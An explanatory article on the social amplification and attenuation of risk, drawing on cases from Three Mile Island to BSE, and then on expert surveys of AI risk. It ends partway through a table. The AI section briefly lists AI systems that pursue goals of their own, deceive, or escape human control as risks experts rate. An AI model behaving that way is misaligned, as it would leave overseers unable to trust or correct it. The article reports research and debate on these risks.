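# Public and expert assessments of AI risk: where public concern is amplified and where it is attenuated

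## What the social amplification of risk means

The social amplification of risk is the process by which scientists, companies, news media, campaign groups, governments and ordinary conversation make the public response to a hazard stronger or weaker than expert assessments would suggest. Roger Kasperson, a geographer at Clark University in Massachusetts, and seven co-authors named the process in a 1988 paper that drew heavily on nuclear power and toxic chemicals. Researchers have since applied the idea to vaccines, opioids and offshore wind farms. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), because people learn about many of AI's dangers from others rather than from harm they have suffered.

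*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) addresses why some accidents that technical experts rated as minor alarmed the public and cost whole industries heavily, while hazards with long, well-documented death tolls, such as smoking and driving without a seat belt, aroused little interest. Psychologists attributed the mismatch to how individuals think, anthropologists to culture, and researchers who studied technological controversies to conflict between interest groups. Researchers in each field tended to treat their own explanation as ruling out the others. Kasperson and his colleagues thought the explanations were compatible and wanted a single framework that included them all, along with engineers' calculations of risk.

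### Technical risk and what it leaves out

Engineers and regulators usually define risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the magnitude of the harm. By this definition, one certain death and a one-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths are equal risks, because each comes to one expected death. Most people also consider whether they chose the exposure, whether they can do anything about it, how familiar it is and how bad the worst case could be. They care who bears the harm, including people not yet born, and whether those managing the hazard acted fairly and in time.

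Kasperson and colleagues accept that the calculation is essential for choosing between two designs or two materials, but they argue that it is too narrow for deciding whether to have the technology at all. They also argue that it omits indirect effects, such as lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost confidence in institutions, which can far outweigh the deaths and injuries. They deny that there is a "true" risk for the public to distort, though critics reply that the framework implicitly treats the expert estimate as the true risk.

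### From risk event to secondary effects

The framework takes its vocabulary from communications theory, in which a transmitter receives signals from a source, strengthens some, weakens or deletes others, adds a few and passes on a new message. Communications theorists call all of this amplification, even the weakening, which is why the framework's name refers only to amplification. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022), a restatement of the idea, uses a narrower sense, in which amplification is a public response stronger than the expert assessment and attenuation is a weaker one.

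The sequence starts with a risk event, such as an accident, a routine release or the discovery of a polluted site. The event produces risk signals, meaning any information about the hazard that reaches people. One signal can carry several layers of meaning. A newspaper may report the fact that a factory emits so many milligrams of a pollutant a day, infer that the emission threatens health, judge it against a standard by saying that it exceeds the legal limit, and invoke a symbol by blaming "big business". "The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988) suggests that adding or removing symbols may alter a message more than anything else a transmitter can do.

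Signals then pass through amplification stations, the people and bodies that receive them, alter them and send them on. The 1988 list includes the scientist who assesses the risk, the institution that manages it, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, public agencies and networks of friends and colleagues. The 2022 list adds social media. The filtering can start with scientists. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with the fumigant ethylene dibromide in 1984, public anxiety about food and groundwater led it to concentrate on those two routes of exposure, although its staff knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians heard from the start about tainted food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

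Everyone who hears the news is a station too. Suppose a resident learns that inspectors have found solvent from a local factory in the town's well. She has to notice the report among everything else she reads (filtering) and work out what it means (decoding). She draws conclusions, usually with mental shortcuts, such as how easily a similar case comes to mind. She attaches values to the news, perhaps because the factory employs her brother or because she has long thought the company careless. She talks to neighbours to find out whether they read it the same way. Then she forms an intention to buy bottled water, sign a petition or do nothing, and acts on it.

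The signal can stop at any of these points. The resident may skip the article, or her neighbours may dismiss it. If this happens across the town, the public response will be weaker than the chemist's findings warrant, even if nobody covers anything up. Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation indispensable because people could not otherwise cope with the number of risks they meet in a day, though it becomes dangerous when the neglected hazard is serious.

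Four features of the information affect the outcome: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what associations its words carry. Heavy coverage can raise alarm even when it is accurate and balanced, because reassurance does not reliably cancel fear. The 1988 paper cites the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Open disagreement among experts tends to increase concern, at least about hazards people already fear, because it suggests that nobody really understands them.

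People's responses to a risk have their own consequences, which the framework calls secondary effects. They include falling sales and house prices, new regulation, protests, higher insurance costs and a lasting stigma on a place or an industry. Other people react to these effects in turn, so the consequences spread outward. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or, worldwide consumption of the cheese, including that made by rival French producers, fell by more than a quarter. Secondary effects can also reduce the physical danger by prompting safety measures, or increase it by creating new hazards.

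The scheme is closer to a checklist than a theory, as Kasperson and colleagues say in their 2022 review. They also report the objection that nobody can test it and that it works only in hindsight. That objection has some force, because once the public reaction is known, it is not hard to find a station that amplified or attenuated the risk. The review also describes a study of the US opioid crisis by Cantor and colleagues, who found the framework useful for organising the history but not for showing whether society's response was appropriate. Most of the research concerns amplification, although attenuation is thought to be as common, so researchers know less about how warnings fade.

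### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal events

The framework does not by itself explain why people react so differently to different hazards. Much of the explanation came from Paul Slovic, a psychologist who co-authored the 1988 paper, and his colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon. They had people rate many hazards on numerical scales and then looked for patterns in the ratings.

In one early study, *Rating the Risks*, experts and three groups of lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, college students, and members of a business club) rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, and the business club ranked it eighth. The experts rated it much lower, and they rated surgery, swimming and X-rays higher than the lay groups did. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with technical estimates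 of annual deaths, which suggests that they took "risk" to mean deaths per year. The correlations for the lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62.

Ignorance of the death toll explains little of that difference. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* points out that lay people give figures somewhat like the technical ones when asked for annual deaths. When the same people judge "risk", they also consider other things, above all the possibility of catastrophe. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in a given year.

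Many of the qualities that people care about go together. Hazards that seem voluntary also tend to seem controllable and well known, for example. Statistical analysis therefore reduces the long list to two main dimensions. One is dread, which combines a gut reaction of fear with the severity of the consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity, or how poorly people think the risk is understood. Slovic and colleagues give examples of each combination:

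| | Well understood | Poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Much dreaded** | coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation | DNA technology, nuclear reactors, orbiting satellites, radioactive waste |
| **Little dreaded** | power mowers, bicycles, cars, recreational boating | microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics |

Dread matters most for how risky lay people think a hazard is and how strictly they want governments to regulate it. Unfamiliarity matters more for the reaction to a particular accident. Safety analysts had proposed to measure the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people as *N* raised to some power α. If α is above 1, a single accident that kills 100 people counts for more than 100 accidents that kill one each. Slovic's group doubted that any such formula could work, since an accident that killed nobody would always have a cost of zero. They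 thought people also treat an accident as information about what may happen next. A signal event, in the sense that grew out of this work, is an incident that people take as evidence of a danger much larger than the harm it did.

Two small experiments support the idea. In the first, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents that differed in their death tolls and in how much they revealed about the hazard. A bus skidding on ice reveals little, while a crash caused by bad steering design in a new car model shows that other cars of that model may be dangerous. The suffering that the women attributed to each accident followed the number of deaths. Their own worry, and the effort they wanted to go into investigating the accident and preventing a repeat, followed how informative the accident was rather than how many people died.

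In the second experiment, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how far an accident killing one or two people would serve as a warning. Their ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unfamiliarity and 0.92 with the two combined, so the two together account for about 85 percent of the variation in ratings between hazards.

These are averages over people, and Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that averaging makes the relationship look stronger. When they compared the ratings of 95 lay people on one hazard at a time, catastrophic potential correlated with perceived risk at only 0.11 on average. Dread and unfamiliarity explain why nuclear power frightens people more than bicycles do, but they are much less useful for explaining why one person fears nuclear power and another does not.

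The 1988 framework, citing Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), includes signal value as one of the routes from information to public response. A train wreck that kills many people may alarm few beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains, while a minor accident in a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause great public alarm.

### Three Mile Island and indoor radon

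The standard case of amplification is the accident of 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open, the operators did not realise it, and the reactor core partly melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, puts the average extra dose for the two million people nearby at about 1 millirem, against about 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. During the accident, people heard that a hydrogen bubble might blow the head off the reactor within two days. The consequences included stricter regulation, stronger opposition to nuclear power and ruinous losses for the plant's owner. The NRC credits the reforms that followed with making American reactors significantly safer, so the response was not simply an overreaction. But Kasperson and colleagues point out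 that operators worldwide also began to shut down and restart their reactors more often for safety checks, and that those are the riskiest phases of operation.

Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, is the opposite case. The EPA's *What are the health effects from exposure to radon?* estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, and the CDC's *Radon and Your Health* ranks it second only to cigarette smoke as a cause of such deaths. The Ohio State University Comprehensive Cancer Center's *Colorless odorless gas likely linked to alarming rise in non-smoking lung cancer* reports a February 2024 survey of 1,006 American adults, in which 75 percent had not had their homes tested for radon and 55 percent were not concerned about exposure. Some of them may live where there is little radon, so their lack of concern may not all be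 attenuation. Unfamiliarity does not obviously explain the contrast with Three Mile Island, since radon is invisible and its effects take decades to appear. A more likely reason is that radon produces no events. No company releases it, no alarm sounds, and a death from it looks like any other death from lung cancer, so the stations have very little to pass on.

### Concern, perceived probability, ranking and salience

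"Public risk perception" can mean several things, and surveys do not always distinguish between them. Concern is how worried people say they are, usually on a scale from "not at all" to "very". Perceived probability is the percentage chance they assign to a defined harm occurring by a defined date. Ranking is where they place a hazard relative to others on a list the researcher supplies. Salience is how important the issue is to them compared with everything else they care about, and it is best measured with an open-ended question about what matters most.

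These measures can give different results for the same people. The lay groups in Oregon gave roughly the same estimates of annual deaths as the experts across a range of hazards, yet two of the three groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item. A researcher who had asked only about deaths would have missed most of the amplification that appeared in the rankings.

Awareness of a risk and concern about it can also move in opposite directions over time. Ireland's EPA, in *Public Attitudes to Radiation in Ireland* (2025), found that the share of adults who had heard of radon fell from 82 percent in 2020 to 71 percent in 2025. Among those who had heard of it, the share who were fairly or very concerned about radon in their homes rose from 25 to 36 percent. Multiplying the two shares for each year shows that concern rose from about 21 to about 26 percent of all adults.

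Comparing the public with experts is also difficult because a technical estimate is a number of deaths or a probability, and no formula converts either into a proper degree of worry. To find out whether the public is more concerned about AI than experts are, a pollster has to ask both groups how worried they are, in the same words. Suppose a member of the public finds AI very worrying but gives a catastrophe a 2 percent chance, while an expert is less worried but gives it a 5 percent chance. Compared with the expert's answers, that person's answers show amplification on concern and attenuation on probability.

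## What earlier hazards show about amplification and attenuation

Comparing many hazards tests the framework better than studying single cases such as Three Mile Island and radon. Ortwin Renn, a sociologist and co-author of the 1988 paper, published such a comparison in 1992 with Kasperson and colleagues. They used a database of 128 hazard events, most from the preceding decade, to examine how far physical harm, press coverage and public perceptions each accounted for the social and economic consequences. *Social amplification of risk*, a 1989 report on the same data, concludes that amplification does much to determine those consequences and varies systematically with the characteristics of the hazard.

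In *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk*, Burns, Slovic and colleagues (1993) reanalysed 108 of the events. The team had picked them from the index of the *New York Times*, taking roughly equal numbers from classes ranging from vaccines and air crashes to nuclear accidents and carbon dioxide emissions. A physicist, a chemist and a geographer scored each event for the number of people exposed, the number hurt, the area affected and the damage to property. A news database supplied the number of follow-up stories and how long they continued. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short version of each story, such as "Child suffers brain damage from routine vaccination". They rated how badly managed the hazard seemed, how much future danger it implied and what they would do about it. Twelve specialists in risk, journalism, law and politics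 scored each event's political and economic impact.

Deaths and injuries predicted the students' reactions poorly. The students said they would do little to prevent deaths in a car accident, but they were highly motivated to act against a pesticide in food. The best predictors of their response were whether they thought managers had been incompetent and whether they expected more danger to come. When a company had corrected a serious hazard voluntarily, the students rated its managers among the most competent in the set. In a 2003 review, Kasperson, Slovic and others reported that, across the 128 events, the number of people exposed affected perceptions more than the number killed or injured, and that the volume of press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical consequences.

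Press coverage helped predict an event's impact. With the other factors held constant, an event one standard deviation above average in coverage was about a third of a standard deviation above average in political and economic impact. But Burns and colleagues could not test whether coverage also drives the public response, since every student read the same amount about every event. The specialists who scored the impact had presumably followed the same news, which may have inflated the link between coverage and impact. For attenuation, the more important limitation is that every event had reached the *New York Times*, so the database leaves out the hazards that nobody reported.

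### Goiânia and the MMR vaccine

In September 1987 two scrap collectors in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, removed the radiation source from a cancer-treatment machine in an abandoned clinic. The source contained a caesium-137 salt that glowed blue in the dark. A junkyard owner bought the remains, friends and relatives came to look, and several families took home rice-sized fragments. Some people daubed the salt on their skin. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) reports four deaths. The authorities monitored about 112,000 people and found contamination in 249, or about one in 450. The worst contamination covered about one square kilometre.

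The Goiânia accident was one of the most serious radiological accidents up to that time, and people in the affected streets had good reason to be frightened. The amplification occurred mostly outside those streets. Petterson (1988), in *Goiania Incident Case Study*, dates the general panic to 1 October 1987, when a television journalist in São Paulo broadcast a long, emotional and, in his view, exaggerated report. Local newspapers had carried the story three days earlier without causing a general panic. Doctors and dentists then refused to treat people without a certificate showing they were free of contamination, and wholesalers sought certificates for all kinds of goods. Petterson had expected these effects to end by March 1988, but they were continuing when he returned in April.

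The authorities also amplified the risk. Under political and social pressure, they set the radiation levels for evacuation and restricted access at about a tenth of the lowest that international bodies recommended. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of waste, more than 275 lorry loads, which the IAEA attributes to the strict limits. Such caution may reassure people, but neighbours who see a crew digging up a garden can also conclude that the garden was dangerous. The IAEA's account and Petterson's both come from interested parties. The IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear technology, and the state of Nevada, which opposed a federal nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, helped pay for Petterson's second visit.

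The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine started with a much weaker signal. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a British doctor, published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. Larger studies, including one of more than half a million Danish children, found no link, and the *Lancet* retracted Wakefield's paper in 2010. In England the share of two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 percent in the mid-1990s to about 80 percent in 2003–04. Measles increased, and distrust spread to other vaccines and to medical authorities.

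Larson, Lin and Goble, in *Vaccines and the Social Amplification of Risk* (2022), regard the internet as one of the main amplifiers. Google was launched in the year of Wakefield's paper, and social media later carried the claim to parents who wanted an explanation for a child's autism. The internet seems to explain the claim's persistence better than the original scare, because Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006, by which time vaccination in England had already reached its low point. Newspapers and broadcasters, which often presented the matter as a dispute between two comparable sides, probably did more to amplify the claim early on. Politicians can also amplify concern. Larson and colleagues describe how a national leader in the Philippines used worries about a dengue vaccine for political ends.

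The MMR scare also shows that amplifying one risk can attenuate another. Parents who overestimated the danger of the vaccine gave too little weight to the danger of measles, and their children were more likely to catch it as a result.

### BSE: when the alarmed were nearer the truth

Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 a government working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that the disease was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong. Ministers emphasised the conclusion much more than the warning. In 1990, after some schools had stopped serving beef, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds,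 was calling for the slaughter of infected herds, but officials treated him as an alarmist.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new form has killed 178 people in Britain. The European Union banned British beef exports, and the government had millions of cattle slaughtered. An official inquiry under Lord Phillips reported in 2000 that ministers had not lied, since they believed the risk was remote. It concluded that they had made a mistake by running a campaign of reassurance because they were so anxious to prevent an alarmist over-reaction.

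A parent who stopped buying beef was amplifying the risk according to the 1990 expert assessment, but had been prudent according to the 1996 one. Whether a response counts as amplification therefore depends partly on the date of the expert assessment. The dissenters were right that people could catch the disease, but the worst forecasts of the death toll were hundreds of times too high. Lacey had feared a far larger epidemic than occurred, and as late as 2000 a team of epidemiologists could not rule out 136,000 deaths.

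### Smoking, climate change and hidden hazards

By 1950, British and American researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In a 1958 Gallup poll, only 44 percent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. The figure reached 78 percent in 1968, four years after the US Surgeon General endorsed the finding. Tobacco companies deliberately attenuated the signal. In 1954 they bought space in hundreds of newspapers to question the evidence and promise research of their own, and in a 1969 memo one of them, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as its product. Many newspapers and magazines that might have pursued the story depended on cigarette advertising. The deaths were also less newsworthy because they happened one at a time, decades after the first cigarette, to people who had chosen to smoke.

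Smoking also shows that whether the public appears to amplify a risk depends on the measure used. The economist Kip Viscusi analysed a 1985 survey in which Americans estimated, on average, that 43 out of 100 smokers would get lung cancer. His own estimate was between 5 and 10. Measured by perceived probability, the public amplified the risk, yet in practice it tolerated smoking, which was killing several hundred thousand Americans a year. Slovic objected that an estimate for smokers in general is a poor guide to what a teenager expects to happen to her, particularly if she plans to quit soon.

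In a 1991 essay, Roger Kasperson and Jeanne Kasperson used the term "hidden hazards" for dangers that grow with little public attention until they have done serious harm. They suggested five reasons for this. "Global elusive" hazards build up slowly across many countries. "Ideological" hazards stay hidden because taking them seriously would mean questioning values that most people hold. "Marginal" hazards fall on people with little power, such as the poor. "Amplification-driven" hazards escape notice because analysts count the direct harm and miss the secondary effects. "Value-threatening" hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond. The categories overlap, and the Kaspersons offered them as a way of looking for neglected risks rather than as a tested theory.

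Climate change is the clearest global elusive hazard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, stated in 2021 that humans had unequivocally warmed the planet. Most Americans accept that the climate is changing, but in an early 2023 survey by the Pew Research Center only 37 percent called it a top priority for the president and Congress, which put it 17th out of 21 issues. The public response is therefore weak, at least in the priority people give the issue. This is partly because oil companies disputed the science, much as tobacco companies did with smoking. Climate change also competes with other issues for news coverage, and the evidence for that effect is more systematic.

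### Competition for news coverage

Most studies of amplification follow one hazard, so they cannot show what happens to the others. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) examines many hazards together. The researchers collected articles that 17 national US news outlets published between January 2000 and July 2021 and kept those that contained the word "risk" and at least one related term, such as "hazard", "threat" or "safety". Removing duplicates and irrelevant topics left 271,854 articles. Software grouped these into 32 topics by which words tended to occur together, and the researchers sorted the topics into seven categories.

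They then searched each category for days with unusually heavy coverage, after allowing for seasonal patterns and long-term trends. A story qualified as a "signal event" if it produced at least two such days within 30 days, with at least 15 articles on each. The term here refers only to the volume of news, and not to how readers interpreted the event. Only 14 events qualified:

- the loss of the space shuttle Columbia
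- the Iraq war
- the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx
- Hurricane Katrina
- the financial crisis
- the Fukushima nuclear disaster
- tensions between the United States and Asian countries
- the 2017 hurricane season
- the American withdrawal from Afghanistan
- five separate strands of the COVID-19 story, from the first outbreak to the vaccines

The 14 events accounted for about 3 percent of the articles, and coverage lasted 40 days on average. Most news about risk therefore concerns routine matters such as crime, illness and road safety. Environment and technology were the smallest categories, with about 6 percent each. Environmental coverage exceeded 1,000 articles only in 2011, and all three environmental signal events were sudden disasters. Bryce and colleagues suggest that climate change produces too few distinct daily events to make headlines. The only signal event in technology was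 the Columbia disaster of 2003. Later technology coverage was spread over many smaller stories, such as data breaches at Target, Yahoo and Equifax.

COVID-19 affected every category. Articles about infectious disease and other health risks rose more than twentyfold during the outbreak, and risk news as a whole rose by 72 percent. Even the entertainment pages had a signal event when sport and shows were cancelled. But coverage of the opioid crisis and of women's health declined. Bryce and colleagues call this crowding out, and believe they are the first to document it with data. Crowding out can reduce attention to a hazard even as it gets worse, without anyone trying to play it down. Opioid overdoses killed about 50,000 Americans in 2019 and about 69,000 in 2020, according to the CDC's death records.

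The study did not include local news or social media, and it did not test whether readers' perceptions changed along with the coverage. It therefore supports the claim that news outlets attenuated these risks, but does not yet show that the public did.

### How risk messages change in conversation

People also pass on what they have read. To study this in the laboratory, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, set up 15 chains of up to ten people to discuss triclosan, an antibacterial chemical that almost none of them knew anything about. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles that gave different views of the chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and counted the facts, reassuring statements and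 alarming statements in them.

The facts disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second conversation and only three, all distorted, reached the end. The chains ended up on different topics, including breastfeeding and Greenpeace protests. Alarming statements survived better than reassuring ones. According to curves fitted to the data, about 24 percent of the initial number of negative statements remained at the tenth position, compared with about 11 percent of the positive ones.

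The message still influenced people after most of its content had gone. The researchers describe the effect with a simple rule, in which both perceived risk and the negativity of the message run from 0 to 1:

*new perception = old perception + s × (negativity of message − old perception)*

Here *s* is the listener's openness to influence, estimated at about 0.45. By this rule, someone who starts at 0.4 and hears a message in which 80 percent of the judgements are negative moves to 0.58. Speakers also altered the message to suit their own views. Those who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements. In computer simulations that combined the two tendencies, groups of like-minded people eventually returned to their starting opinion and often became more extreme, even if the original message contradicted that opinion.

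The participants were already wary of chemicals in food and cosmetics, with an average score of 0.65, so the experiment does not demonstrate a general drift towards alarm. In the simulations, a group that began unworried made the message more reassuring. Conversation could attenuate a warning by the same mechanism when most people consider the hazard harmless.

In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) tested whether dread affects how information changes as it passes from person to person. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, for 14 chains with eight positions each. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy and seven with food additives, which participants dreaded less. The first person in each chain read articles containing 21 positive and 21 negative statements and wrote a message for the next person. Over the whole chain, 74 percent of the judgements about nuclear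 energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. The negative share rose significantly along the nuclear chains but not along the food additive chains. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up amplification, but their direct test found no significant difference in the rate of change between the two topics. The evidence is therefore firmer that dreaded topics attract more negative messages than that messages about them become negative faster.

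At the sixth position, each chain split into two branches. One sixth person received the previous message and the original balanced articles, and the other received only the message. People who received the articles distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent for those who didn't, but the articles did not significantly reduce the negativity. Jagiello and Hills had only seven chains on each topic and could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the result gives little support to the hope that supplying balanced facts will undo an alarm. Participants who knew more about the subject beforehand changed their opinions less.

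Amplification also depends on how stressed the speaker is. In *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* (2020), Popovic, Bentele and colleagues asked 146 people to read articles about triclosan and write a message about it. Half had first been put under stress by giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Their concern rose by 11 points out of 100, compared with 23 points among the unstressed participants. About 80 percent of the judgements in the articles were negative, and the unstressed participants' messages had roughly the same balance. In this case, the articles' writers and editors had done most of the amplifying before any participant passed the information on.

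### Conditions to check against AI

The cases suggest which conditions tend to amplify public concern and which tend to attenuate it, but these are hypotheses, because researchers chose many of the cases for their striking outcomes. AI meets some conditions of each kind, so the public response would probably be strong for a sudden incident with a company to blame and weak for damage that accumulates slowly.

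| Condition | Earlier example | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours amplification** | | |
| Many people feel exposed, even if few are hurt | Goiânia | Yes. People encounter AI at work, at school and on their phones. |
| An event suggests that worse is to come | Three Mile Island | Partly. The feared outcomes are catastrophic and the technology is poorly understood, but no single accident defines AI in the public mind. |
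| Managers seem incompetent or untrustworthy | The 128-hazard study | Possibly. A few well-known companies are easy to blame, if people judge them to be careless. |
| Experts appear to disagree | MMR | Yes, especially about existential risk. |
| **Favours attenuation** | | |
| Harm is slow, scattered or hard to trace | Smoking, climate change | Yes for lost skills or gradual dependence on AI, but not for a sudden disaster. |
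| People choose the product and enjoy it | Smoking | Yes for willing users, but not for people whose employer or government imposes it. |
| Industry or government has reason to reassure | Smoking, BSE | Partly. AI companies want customers, but some of their leaders also issue warnings. |
| Bigger stories take up the news | Opioids during COVID-19 | At times, as with any hazard that has to compete with wars and elections. |
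| Technology changes faster than institutions can respond | The Kaspersons' value-threatening hazards | Yes. |

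## How experts assess AI risk

Experts assess the risk of radon by estimating deaths per year. AI has no equivalent estimate because the outcomes people fear most from it have not happened, so researchers have to ask experts for their judgement, which varies a great deal. Researchers who had published papers on AI gave a median probability of 5 percent to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Leading figures in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such outcomes, gave a median of 25 percent. To judge whether the public amplifies or attenuates the risk, one first has to choose which experts to compare it with.

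### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

The 5 percent figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. It offered each person $50 or a donation to charity, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent of those whose addresses worked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

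Respondents had to put a probability on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts varied the cause and the deadline, and gave each person one of three versions at random:

| Stated cause | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
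| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If five people answered 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. A journalist could accurately report the same answers as "one in 20" or "about one in six."

In the last row, people asked about losing control of AI gave higher figures than those asked about AI advances in general, as also happened in 2022. This is odd because losing control is only one of the ways AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more probable than all of them combined. Perhaps a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Questions about timing were even more sensitive to wording. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance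 of it automating every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

Nearly everyone also answered a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines would one day exist and to divide 100 percent probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The extremely bad category, with extinction as its example, received a median of 5 percent and a mean of 9 percent. Good outcomes were rated more likely than bad ones by 68 percent of respondents, but nearly half of this group still gave the extremely bad category 5 percent or more. On a separate list of possible harms, the spread of false information ranked highest, and 86 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

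These results are now out of date. The respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within about 27 years. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

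Opinion has probably moved since 2023, when about 35 percent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38 percent said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher, so they are only loosely comparable.

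### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions are framed from the perspective of people who already fear existential risk. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will arrive, which not every AI researcher accepts, and he thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would rather see careful analysis of each risk than guesses from people who do not have to justify them.

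Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Some critics also distrusted the survey's funding because part of it came from donors associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

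Grace's reply is that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, whatever other surveys ask. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she adds that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about it, and the answers show that this is false. She also gives reasons to doubt that worried researchers flooded the survey:

- The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress".
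- About 95 percent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have walked out in protest.
- Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median, 5 percent.

These replies deal fairly well with the concern about who answered. Dietterich objects to an assumption in the wording of the broader question, but the three questions about extinction do not include it. The median was at least 5 percent with or without the assumption, so it does not explain the figure.

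His wider point is harder to dismiss. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may still answer a few percent, because a request for a percentage invites a whole number. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk that were nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events. AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other researchers. This is a reasonable defence of the median as a record of what researchers believe, but it does not show that the belief is well founded, and AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough estimates.

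### The MIT Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see how the others answered and why, and can revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run in three rounds between September and November 2025. The research team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, wanted to compare 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The experts included technical researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

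For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things that are hard to price, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

The experts did this first for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. On average they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They then repeated this for "pragmatic mitigations", in which companies and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the averages for the five risks they rated most severe overall.

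| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
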